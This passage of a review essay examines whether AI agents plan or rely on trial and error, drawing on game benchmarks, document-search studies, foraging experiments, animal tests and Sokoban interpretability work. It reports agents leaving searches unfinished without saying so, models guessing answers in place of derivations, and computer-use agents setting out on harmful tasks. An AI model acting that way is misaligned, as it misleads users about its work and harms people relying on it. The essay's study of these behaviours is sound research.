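Token cost is an even poorer measure of how much an agent searched once the agent can run code. A computer can check a million positions in a simple simulation in seconds, without the language model producing any more tokens. Zeng and colleagues found that Schema lowered token costs on DiG-bench, another set of games with hidden rules, from $4.00 to $3.40 per completed level. But that saving would be about the same whether the program examined a hundred positions or a million. To measure how much the agent searched, researchers would have to record the positions examined.

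### Seeing the board, learning the rules and planning

Several papers from 2026 examine which ability the scores mostly reflect. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that it is perception. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in four forms. When the model received the grid as 4,096 numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions. A description of the layout reduced this to 12, and the ability to write code reduced it to 6. A person needs about 10.

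The differences are large, but they come from a single trial on one easy level. In another test on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone and succeeded in six actions after Banwait added a briefing. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and had only misread the screen, but the briefing also explained the game's mechanics, so the model no longer had to discover the rules. Banwait's estimate that "perceptual misinduction" caused 72% of the lost score on games where the agent got stuck has the same problem, because the term covers wrong beliefs about what an object does as well as what it is.

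The difference was smaller for Banwait's own agent, Sarbloh, which scored 59.4% on the public games without its written briefing on the objects and layout and 63.5% with it. The briefing is only one part of Sarbloh's perception system, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of perception as a whole. With the full system, Sarbloh scored 16.53% on the hidden contest games, which are harder.

Zeng and colleagues argue for the program-like model of the game. They removed parts of Schema one at a time and ran each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

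| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking of the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| No built-in search | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14.1 points, and removing the search tools lowered it by 13.7. With only ten games, that difference is too small to rank modelling above planning. The experiment may even understate the value of planning, because the agent without search tools could still plan by reasoning. Knowing the rules was not enough for such an agent to play efficiently on level 5 of ls20, where its program correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded so far. It worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the complete version took 65.

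The largest loss came from letting the agent carry on after a failed prediction. On level 2 of ls20, an agent allowed to do this assumed that it could reuse the refuelling stations. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, this version took 58% of its actions after a prediction had already failed. An agent that plans can therefore still waste many actions if it keeps following a plan after evidence that the plan is wrong.

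In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes building a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas about a game in short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices rather than to any single one.

A longer game, MazeBench, provided evidence of planning that an action count alone could not. In its world of 256 connected rooms, Schema with GPT-6 Astra learned that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it entered a new ice maze and added the layout to its program. It used A*, a search method that concentrates on the most promising routes, to find a 38-action path to a gem. It followed the whole path, and every step turned out as the program had predicted.

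## Do agents that search for information plan, or keep trying until something works?

An agent that searches a large collection of documents uses queries to find out where the answer is, much as an agent in an unfamiliar game uses actions to learn the rules. The search agent can think each query through, or keep trying different words until it finds something useful. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, from March 2026, concludes that even the best agents use brute force to make up for weak planning.

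The study's benchmark, MADQA, has 2,250 human-written questions about the 800 documents, which range from tax filings to restaurant menus. One question asks for the total excess revenue from building permits in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No single document covers the whole period, so an agent has to find two reports and combine their figures. People and agents answered 500 of the questions using a keyword search engine.

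People and the best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, both ended with a success rate of about 82%, although after one query people were at about 50% and Gemini at about 12%. They also succeeded on partly different questions. Only the people were right on 54 questions and only Gemini on 53. On the other 393, or 79%, both were right or both were wrong. Two test-takers with these success rates would agree on about 71% of questions even if their successes were unrelated, because each is usually right. Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 when agreement is no higher than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was only 0.24 for people and Gemini, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy.

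When only the people failed, they had usually found the right page but misread it, for example by overlooking the word "not" in a question. When only Gemini failed, it was equally likely to have missed the right document or misread the right page. The low κ shows that people and Gemini had different weaknesses, but not which of them planned.

### Does extra effort pay off?

The study also uses the Kuiper statistic to measure how accuracy changes with effort. It sorts an agent's questions by the number of steps the agent took, from fewest to most, and keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each right answer adds 1 minus the agent's average accuracy, and each wrong answer subtracts the average accuracy. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest.

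Suppose two agents each answer four of six questions correctly, so their average accuracy is 0.67. A right answer adds 0.33 and a wrong one subtracts 0.67.

| Steps taken | Agent A | A's running total | Agent B | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | 0.33 | Right | 0.33 |
| 3 | Right | 0.67 | Wrong | −0.33 |
| 4 | Right | 1.00 | Right | 0.00 |
| 5 | Right | 1.33 | Right | 0.33 |
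| 8 | Wrong | 0.67 | Wrong | −0.33 |
| 9 | Wrong | 0.00 | Right | 0.00 |

Agent A fails on the two questions it works on longest, and its statistic is 1.33 − 0 = 1.33. Agent B's failures are spread out, and its statistic is 0.33 − (−0.33) = 0.67.

On the 500 test questions, people scored 14.6 and the agents scored between 22.9 and 73.2. Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.8 with the search engine. These scores are much larger than the example's because the running total can drift further over 500 questions. At 82% accuracy, chance would produce a score of about 11 if effort and accuracy were unrelated, so the people's score is not far above chance and Gemini's is well above it.

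The study takes this as a sign that people are better at judging how much effort a question deserves. It says people quickly change strategy when a query fails, while agents often persist with small rewordings. But it also warns that a low score can mean indifference to effort, since an agent that took a random number of steps on every question would get one too. Steps also involve different amounts of work in different systems. When the researchers counted tokens or time instead of steps for six of the agents, some scores changed by more than a quarter, although none fell to the human level.

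A high score doesn't necessarily mean wasted effort either. Hard questions take more searching and go wrong more often, so an agent that sensibly works longer on them will score high, like Agent A. If Agent A had instead recognised its two hopeless questions immediately and given up on each after one step, those questions would move to the top of the list, and the running total would fall to −1.33 before climbing back to zero. The statistic would still be 1.33, even though the agent had saved 15 steps.

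### Were the agents using brute force?

The best agents in the study don't closely fit the description of brute force, which makes little use of what earlier trials revealed. Each agent had at most ten steps, and each search returned five pages, so it could see no more than 50 of the collection's 18,619 pages. Fifty pages picked at random would include a particular page about 0.3% of the time. The search engine explains some of the agents' success, but an agent still has to choose good search terms.

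When their first query missed the right document, the best agents, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, eventually found it more than 90% of the time, about as often as people did. The more successful agents generally changed their queries more from one search to the next. GPT-4.1 Nano barely changed its queries and recovered from a failed first query only 12% of the time. The more successful agents seem to work by trial and error and learn from their failures, though a very different query could also be a fresh guess.

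Gemini's 12% after one query is weak evidence that its first query was bad. That query found the right document about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for people, and other models could guess between 9% and 15% of the answers without seeing any documents. The curve probably shows when Gemini chose to answer during a ten-step run, not what it could have answered if a tester had stopped it after one query. Gemini may have searched again before answering. If another query takes almost no effort, a quick first query can be sensible, while a person who spends about two minutes on a question has more reason to think before typing.

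People could also leaf through a whole document once they found it, while an agent needed another search to see more pages. The query count doesn't reflect this advantage, which may explain why people did much better than Gemini when the evidence was on several pages of one document (80% against 67%). When the evidence was spread across different documents, people scored 72%, Gemini 73% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 82%. Those questions seem to need the most planning, so the results don't suggest that people planned better. However, about 83% of the benchmark's questions need only one page of evidence.

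The evidence of brute force is stronger for the other agents. People's first query missed the right document on 118 questions, while most agents missed it on 250 to 380. But the study's newest model dates from December 2025, and the leading developers have since replaced all the models it tested.

### When reading everything is the right strategy

Some requests leave little alternative to brute force. Finding every medical paper that reports a certain side effect requires checking every paper, unless a reliable clue rules some out. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) gave newer agents ten tasks of this kind in medicine, law, programming and fact-checking. The full collections held between 4,676 and 290,956 documents, and about one in twenty documents was relevant.

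They compared three leading agents against a simple program that had a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document. In the table, recall is the share of relevant documents that the agent found, and precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant. The results come from random halves of the collections.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Tokens used per token in the collection | Average cost |
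|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 | $29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 | $317 |

Sol and Astra used very few tokens because they read very little. In one task, the agent had to find every statement that contradicted the passage paired with it. Sol looked at 295 pairs, wrote rules to detect signs of contradiction such as negations and mismatched dates, and applied them to all 290,956 pairs. It refined the rules several times after looking at samples of the matches. Sol saw just over 1% of the pairs itself and found 17.7% of the contradictions. Claude Opus 5.5 split the same collection into 179 batches, had a smaller model read them, and found 79.7%.

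Sol's method was cleverer than reading everything, and it made more use of what earlier trials had revealed. It did badly because two statements can contradict each other without containing any words that signal the contradiction. It also got worse as the collections grew. Sol and Astra found 80% and 84% of the relevant documents in a tenth of each collection, but only 48% and 53% in the full collections, while Opus stayed above 80%.

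Brute force is therefore the right strategy when missing an item matters a lot, no easily checked clue reliably identifies the relevant items, and checking all of them is feasible. An agent can also choose brute force as part of a plan. Opus divided the documents among smaller models in 99 of its 100 runs, although the software it ran in makes this easy.

Reading every document can produce many false alarms when few are relevant. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are relevant, and an agent recognises 93% of the relevant ones but wrongly flags 7% of the others. It returns about 46 relevant documents and 66 irrelevant ones, so its precision is 41%. If half the documents were relevant, the same agent's precision would be 93%. Zhang and colleagues found that all three leading agents did very well on samples of 100 documents in which half were relevant, so part of their weaker performance on the full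 task must come from the rarity of relevant documents rather than from poor searching.

Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check the weak model's list. Judging by the table, this list holds roughly a tenth of each collection, so the stronger model would have relatively little to check. But this check could not recover the 19% of relevant documents that the weak model missed.

An agent that uses few tokens may also have left the job unfinished without saying so. In 184 of their 200 runs, Sol and Astra did not mention in their final message that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus said that its results might be incomplete, even though it had read far more.

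### Searching more and searching better

Many tasks call for one very good option rather than every relevant item. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 281 travel-planning tasks, such as finding the cheapest combination of flight and hotel for a trip to Yellowstone. The leading models usually met all the traveller's requirements on 70% to 90% of tasks, but they found one of the best plans on only 20% to 60%. The researchers could rank the plans because they had used a program to list every possible combination.

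The paper defines search effort as the number of different valid requests an agent makes to the booking tools, and search yield as the number of different hotel, flight and permit offers it gets back. More requests don't always return more offers. One broad request might return 200 hotels, for an effort of 1 and a yield of 200, while ten narrow requests might return only 15. Neither number shows whether the agent chose its requests well, since narrow requests may be better if they go straight to the cheapest hotels.

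Stronger models generally had higher effort and yield. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on the tasks where it made more than 30 requests. Qin and colleagues suggest that it struggled to use so much information, but harder tasks also need more requests, which could produce the same pattern. When the model could write code, it often made more than 30 requests and still did well, and the share of tasks on which its plan ranked in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%. Code makes it easy to search systematically and compare many offers, so a more thorough search became more useful.

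One case study does look like planning. When asked for the cheapest trip in August, GPT-5 checked which dates fell midweek, predicted that fares would be lower then, and sampled flights from early, middle and late August. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two dates without giving a reason and booked a hotel for the wrong nights. But this was a single request, and the researchers had asked both models to explain their search strategy. That may have led GPT-5 to plan, or to describe its choices as a plan.

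In a larger experiment, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked for features of a search that predict how well it turns out. Six AI research agents tried to improve existing machine-learning code on 18 tasks. They all used GPT-5.4 and the same editing tools, and each could run 100 experiments per attempt, but they differed in how they chose what to try next. The researchers calculated 12 statistics for each of 324 attempts and correlated each statistic with the final improvement. The table shows six of the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

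| Search statistic | Correlation with final improvement |
|---|---|
| Best result so far, averaged over the attempt | +0.784 |
| Experiments until the first improvement | −0.291 |
| Number of directions in which the code changed | −0.140 |
| Greatest distance from the original code | +0.115 |
| Variety of solutions tried | +0.012 |
| Tokens used | −0.005 |

The largest correlation arises partly because the average of the best results so far includes the final one. Differences between tasks probably inflate it too. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible improvement, every agent averaged at least 0.79 on one task, and none averaged more than 0.014 on another. Easy tasks produce early, large gains whatever the agent does. With 12 statistics tested, the weak correlations for direction and distance could easily be due to chance.

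Zou and colleagues conclude that no single feature of the search determines the result. Of the two best agents, one kept a change only if it immediately improved the result, and the other explored a branching tree of alternatives. Their average improvements were 0.192 and 0.193.

The simple method did best on tasks where small changes often helped, and poorly where most changes failed. The researchers therefore built an agent that starts with the simple method and explores several alternatives once progress stalls. Its average was slightly higher, at 0.208. Whether simple trial and error is good enough seems to depend on the task, just as the nearest-neighbour rule works on some layouts of fruit trees but not others. However, the researchers sorted the tasks into these two groups only after seeing the results.

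### Right answers found by guessing and checking

A language model can also use trial and error without searching documents or running experiments. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (August 2026) examined 3,528 written solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers that a model had reached by guessing, numerical search or trying candidates when the problem called for a derivation. The share of correct answers reached this way ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

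Such shortcuts were more common on harder problems. They appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions. Newer versions of a model generally used fewer, although Claude Opus 4.8 used more than Opus 4.7.

Ren and colleagues don't count trying candidates as a shortcut when it is a standard method for the problem and the check is conclusive. This rule is hard to apply to one of their own examples, in which a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root of the number, which is about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers nearby until the product matched. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it replaced the intended reasoning. But a number can be written as a product of primes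 in only one way, so the match proves the answer. The sixth root also narrowed the search to a few dozen candidates, much as the clue to the lock's code left only ten.

The percentages are also uncertain, because a panel of AI models did the judging. On a sample that experts had also labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as underestimates, but with these error rates the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%. For example, if 10 of 100 solutions used shortcuts, it would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 15 others, so it would report 21%. The panel must make fewer false alarms on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

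The researchers also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, shortcuts fell from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems solved with a sound derivation also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The models apparently could not derive answers to most of the problems they had solved by guessing and checking.

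## Which tests can reveal planning when efficiency cannot?

The results of two 2025 foraging studies seem to conflict on whether an AI agent has to predict the future to forage well. The conflict concerns two kinds of agent that learn from rewards. Model-based agents learn a predictive model of their surroundings, called a world model. Model-free agents are built without one and learn only which actions tend to lead to rewards.

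*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compares a model-based agent, DreamerV2, with two model-free ones, PPO and R2D2. Each agent had to collect reward from two patches that were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. A patch gave about 30 points for the first step an agent spent in it and 1% less for each step after that, and it darkened as its reward fell. R2D2 learned nothing, so the researchers dropped it. They tested the best version of each remaining agent 25 times at each distance.

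DreamerV2 usually left patches slightly later than the optimal time given by the marginal value theorem. PPO's leaving times were far from optimal at every distance between patches. It stayed longest where the patches were closest together, which is where it should have left soonest, and it wandered on its way between them. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than the pursuit of reward alone, drives efficient patch-leaving.

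The comparison is too weak to show this. The researchers did not tune any of the agents' settings, and R2D2's complete failure suggests that some settings didn't suit the task. Leaving at the right time also brings little extra reward. With patches 3 squares apart, the best stay is about 24 steps, but an agent that stays for 47 still earns about 95% as much per step. An agent that learns only from reward may need a lot of practice to notice the difference.

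Model-free agents can learn it with more training. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 of them on nearly the same task in a three-dimensional world, for about 120 million steps instead of 1.5 million. The agents stayed in a patch almost 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches. On average they left 15.8 steps later than is optimal under the theorem. But the researchers had trained them to value a reward less the longer they had to wait for it, which makes a distant fresh patch less attractive. Given this discounting, the agents' timing was close to optimal.

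DreamerV2's good timing isn't evidence of planning either. DreamerV2 trains its policy on 15-step sequences simulated by its world model, but the trained policy picks each action without looking ahead.

The other 2025 study, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found what looks like planning in agents that have no world model. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid in which an agent sees only the nearest 9 by 11 squares. The agent has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. It earns reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half, and every episode has a new map. The agents learned with PPO, the method that did badly in the patch task, and had a recurrent network, which serves as a memory by carrying information from one step to the next.

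These agents explored in widening loops around their starting point, then began to walk directly between food sites they had found. The researchers analysed 7,978 choices five agents made about which site to revisit. The agents favoured sites they had visited recently and sites where they had seen many cows, and slightly avoided those where they had met predators.

Simpler explanations fit these choices too. The analysis did not include each site's distance, so the preference for recently visited sites may partly be a preference for near ones. The researchers also set the time of each choice at 50 steps before the agent ate, so a site that the agent merely came across would count as one it had chosen. Comparing the agent with a heuristic null model that always walks to the nearest remembered site would show how much of its behaviour the heuristic leaves unexplained. In a later article with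 the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) concede that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish implicit planning from a simple heuristic.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. PPO trained for 3 billion steps in ForageWorld, 2,000 times as many as in the patch task, so its failure in the patch task is poor evidence about what agents without a world model can learn. Its success in ForageWorld doesn't show that it plans, because efficient foraging doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Psychologists had the same problem with rats, and dealt with it by changing something about the task and watching what the animal did next.

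### Hidden food and blocked paths

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let some rats explore a maze without food for ten days, then began putting food at the end. Within about a day, these rats made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned the layout before there was any food, which psychologists call latent learning. An agent that learns only which actions lead to reward should have learned nothing in those ten days.

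A researcher could run this test on an AI agent by letting it explore without reward, showing it the goal once, and counting the trips it needs before it goes there efficiently. Quick success would show that the agent had stored knowledge of the layout and could apply it to a new goal. *Latent learning* (2025) applies the idea to AI systems and argues that episodic memory, a record of particular experiences, helps them reuse what they have learned. The paper cites the "reversal curse", in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

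Tolman and Honzik also tested detours. Their rats learned a short, a medium and a long path to food, and preferred them in that order. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch. When the researchers blocked that stretch, most rats that ran into the block came back and took the long path. A rat that followed its next-best habit would have tried the medium path.

When an AI agent's usual route is blocked, its first attempt afterward matters most, because any agent that keeps learning may eventually find another way. Sutton's blocked maze for Dyna was an early test of this kind. Opening a shortcut is a harder test because the old route still works, so the agent may never look for a better one.

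An agent that met many detours in training could also pass by habit. Researchers can reduce this risk by reserving some kinds of layout for the test. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes software they can use to do this. It simulates a laboratory arena with ramps, tunnels and movable boxes, comes with 900 tasks based on animal research, and lets researchers generate thousands of variations.

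### Making the reward worthless

Another test changes the value of the goal but leaves the route to it unchanged. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away, gave the rats pellets, and made them ill. When they returned the lever, these rats pressed it less than other rats did, as if they had connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with illness. Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing, apparently from habit. The lever must deliver no pellets during this final stage, because a rat that received one could learn by trial and error to press less.

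Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, ran a similar test on AI agents. Their environment has two goals, worth 4 and 2 points, so an agent learns to head for the 4-point goal from almost everywhere. The researchers then cut that goal's reward to 1 point and started every episode in a small zone around it that the agent could not leave. The agent could discover the lower reward but not practise going anywhere else. An agent that used its model properly would work out that it should now head for the 2-point goal from the rest of the map.

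Three simple model-based agents learned the original task on a grid about equally fast, but only one switched goals after the reward was lowered. That agent used its model to update its estimates for places all over the map. Another updated only the estimate for its current position, so the lower reward never affected its choices elsewhere. The third predicted two steps ahead, but on the assumption that it would keep behaving as before.

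Comparing only the scores would have favored a model-free agent over the two model-based agents that failed. The model-free agent kept heading for the devalued goal, as expected, but it still collected 1 point there, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and reached neither goal.

DreamerV2 also adapted poorly in Wan and colleagues' version of the test with a simulated two-jointed arm. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this agent's efficient foraging to prediction, yet it failed to apply its predictions when one reward changed. An earlier study, *The LoCA Regret* (2020), found that MuZero, another model-based agent, adapted much better than a model-free agent but fell well short of the ideal.

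Failing this test doesn't prove that an agent can't use a model, though, because the model may have learned from outdated data. DreamerV2 trains its world model on a store of past experience, in which old records still show the goal giving its former reward. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), DreamerV2 adapted once the store discarded outdated records from the area that had changed.

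### Repeating what paid

The two-step task distinguishes an agent that repeats rewarded actions from one that uses its knowledge of how the task works. Suppose a player presses button A or button B. A leads to room X 70% of the time and room Y 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each room sometimes gives a prize, and the chances of a prize change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Now suppose the player presses A, lands in Y, which is unlikely after A, and wins a prize. A player that repeats rewarded actions will press A again, while one that uses the task's structure will press B, because B is more likely to lead back to Y. If it thinks that Y gives a prize 60% of the time and X 40%, pressing B gives it a 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% chance of a prize, and pressing A gives it 46%.

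| What happened last time | Repeats what paid | Uses the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, prize | Same button | Same button |
| Unusual room, prize | Same button | Other button |
| Usual room, no prize | Other button | Other button |
| Unusual room, no prize | Other button | Same button |

Only the trials that end in the unusual room distinguish the two players. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues found that people's choices mixed both patterns.

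In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used model-free learning to train a recurrent network on a version of this task, and it chose as if it used the task's structure. The network may have learned how the buttons lead to the rooms, but with enough practice an agent could also play well by memorising the right-hand column of the table, without predicting anything. A tester could distinguish these explanations by swapping the buttons' usual rooms partway through. An agent that had only memorised the column would then treat the wrong rooms as unusual. But an agent that had practised with swaps might pass by memorising a longer rule that accounts for them.

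### Looking inside the agent

An agent might pass a behavioural test by following a rule that nobody tested for, so some researchers look for plans in the agent's network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts a ForageWorld agent's position from its network's activity. The formula predicted positions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead better than their chance baseline, which they take as a sign of planning.

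An agent's future position can be predictable even if it has no plan. The ForageWorld agents slept, without moving, for about a quarter of their steps, and they repeatedly walked between the same sites. An agent's current position and recent movements would therefore help to predict where it will be later.

Even if a network contains information about the future, the agent may not use it. The sound of a car's engine may reveal that the driver is about to turn off the motorway, but muffling the engine won't prevent the turn. In ForageWorld, the position signal came from an extra training task in which the agent had to report where it was relative to its starting point. When the researchers trained agents without this task, the formula's predictions fell to chance, but the agents moved in much the same way.

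That doesn't prove the original agents ignored the signal. The agents trained without the extra task did worse in large arenas, and they may have learned another way to navigate. A more direct test would change the signal inside a trained agent and check whether the agent goes somewhere else.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, but its network runs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

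To find the plans, they fitted probes, which are simple formulas like the one used in ForageWorld. For each square of the board, one probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Probes that read the network's activity did far better than probes that read only the board, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict these moves. The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

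These routes seem to develop through search, with some growing forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one example, the agent began with an appealing route, dropped it as unworkable and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate.

The researchers then altered the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the activity pattern that means "never" to the squares on the short route. They also gave one other square the pattern for a move that starts the long route. They counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table gives the success rates for each of the network's three layers.

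| What the researchers redirected | Layer | Patterns from the probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results show that the agent uses the signals, but they don't show on their own that it uses them to plan. The researchers added the "never" pattern again at every step, so an agent that only checked the next square before moving would also have avoided the short route. The case for planning needs both this experiment and the evidence of search. It is also supported by the fact that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the stage of training when its plans became easy to decode.

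In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the planning procedure in a Sokoban network that had also learned without being given a world model. Some of its connections encode how each move changes a box's position, so the network had learned part of a world model itself. These connections extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge. This is stronger evidence of planning than decoding alone because it explains how the network produces the plan.

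Sokoban is a favourable case, however, because each square of the board has its own place in these networks, so researchers know where to look for a plan about that square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Where planning pays

A test can fail to detect planning because the environment gives an agent no reason to plan. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* simulated a prey animal that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety from a predator. The planning prey imagined up to 5,000 future situations before each move, enough to look about six moves ahead. The habitual prey picked a route that had worked before and followed it to the end.

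Prey that acted from habit did as well as prey that planned in open spaces, where both mostly kept to the edges, and in very cluttered ones, where there were few ways through. Planning was clearly better only in moderate clutter, which offered several good routes and places to hide. Even there, planning prey that could see only a few squares ahead did no better than habitual prey that could see far. Testing either kind of prey in an open space would therefore not reveal whether it could plan.

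Prey that planned only when entering and crossing well-connected areas, and otherwise acted from habit, survived about as often as prey that planned every move. A test in a corridor could therefore miss planning that the same agent does at a junction.

The simulations probably exaggerate the benefit of planning. The supplement to *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* explains that the prey had a perfect map and did more computation than any real animal could. The planning prey also had an accurate model of how the predator would move. The habitual prey could not change course when the predator came into view, so prey with a simple rule for dodging might have closed some of the gap without planning.

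*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) included simple rules and made the agents learn their own maps. Each day, an agent had to find its way to food in the corner of a 15-by-15 grid with barriers on 30% of its squares. About 10% of the barriers moved each night, so the agents faced a kind of detour test every morning. They could see only the squares next to them, and 2% of their moves went wrong. The table shows how many steps they took to reach the food. All but the random agent and the one with complete knowledge had a fallback if their main method failed.

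| Main method | Fallback | Average steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | – | 1,965 | 1,200 |
| Follow the smell of food | Random moves, without turning straight back | 200 | 37 |
| Follow the smell of food | Go to the least-visited square | 99 | 33 |
| Repeat yesterday's path | Go to the least-visited square | 209 | 155 |
| Plan on a remembered map | Go to the least-visited square | 80 | 35 |
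| Plan with complete knowledge | – | 15.5 | 14 |

The agent that planned on a remembered map had the best average step count of the realistic agents, but its median was no better than that of an agent that followed the smell of the food and otherwise went to the least-visited square. The comparison is a little unfair to the planner, which could not smell and had to search for the food on the first day. Without that day, its average was 50 steps. Still, an observer who saw only a typical day's step count could not have told which of the two agents planned.

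On larger grids where every move went as intended, the planner needed less than a thirtieth as many steps as the agent that combined smell with random moves. As more moves went wrong, the planner increasingly lost track of its position, and eventually the smell-following agent did better. Madani and colleagues left out the computation each agent used, which would count against planning.

Memory mattered as much as planning when the food moved. In one experiment, the food alternated between two corners from day to day. A planner that remembered only the previous day had a map that always pointed to the wrong corner, so it took 178 steps on average, slightly more than the agent that combined smell with random moves. With two days of memory, the same planner took 28 steps.

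## Does a low efficiency score mean poor ability or weak pursuit of the goal?

A step count can't show whether an agent lacks an ability or has it and rarely uses it. The planner kept going to the wrong corner because its memory lasted only one day, and trying harder would not have helped. Another agent might take just as many steps because it has a good map but rarely uses it.

The difference matters for safety because a lack of ability may disappear with the next model. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), Shayegani, Hines and colleagues gave nine models control of a simulated desktop computer and assigned them 90 tasks that a careful agent would question. One task was to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. An AI judge recorded how often each model set out to do something harmful or senseless, and how often it succeeded. The table shows the results for four of the models.

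| Model | Set out to do it | Did it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |

Llama set out to do harm most often of the four, although it looks the safest if you read only the last column. A more capable model with the same tendencies would do more damage. An agent that underuses its abilities poses a different risk, because a new prompt or some extra training might make it much more effective without giving it any new skill.

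### Comparing an agent with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how fully an agent uses its abilities. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R_agent − R_random)/(R_full − R_random)

R_agent is the agent's average result, R_random is the average result of choosing actions at random, and R_full is the result expected if the agent fully used its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully used those abilities, and a score of 0 means it did no better than random. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated the agent's abilities. R_full is different for each agent, whereas SPL and K compare every agent with the same baseline.

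Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 cm. On average, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall, and a tower of the two tallest is 17 cm. A strong agent can measure well enough to find the two tallest every time, but it often stops measuring too soon. A weak agent measures poorly but nearly always does as well as it can.

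| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
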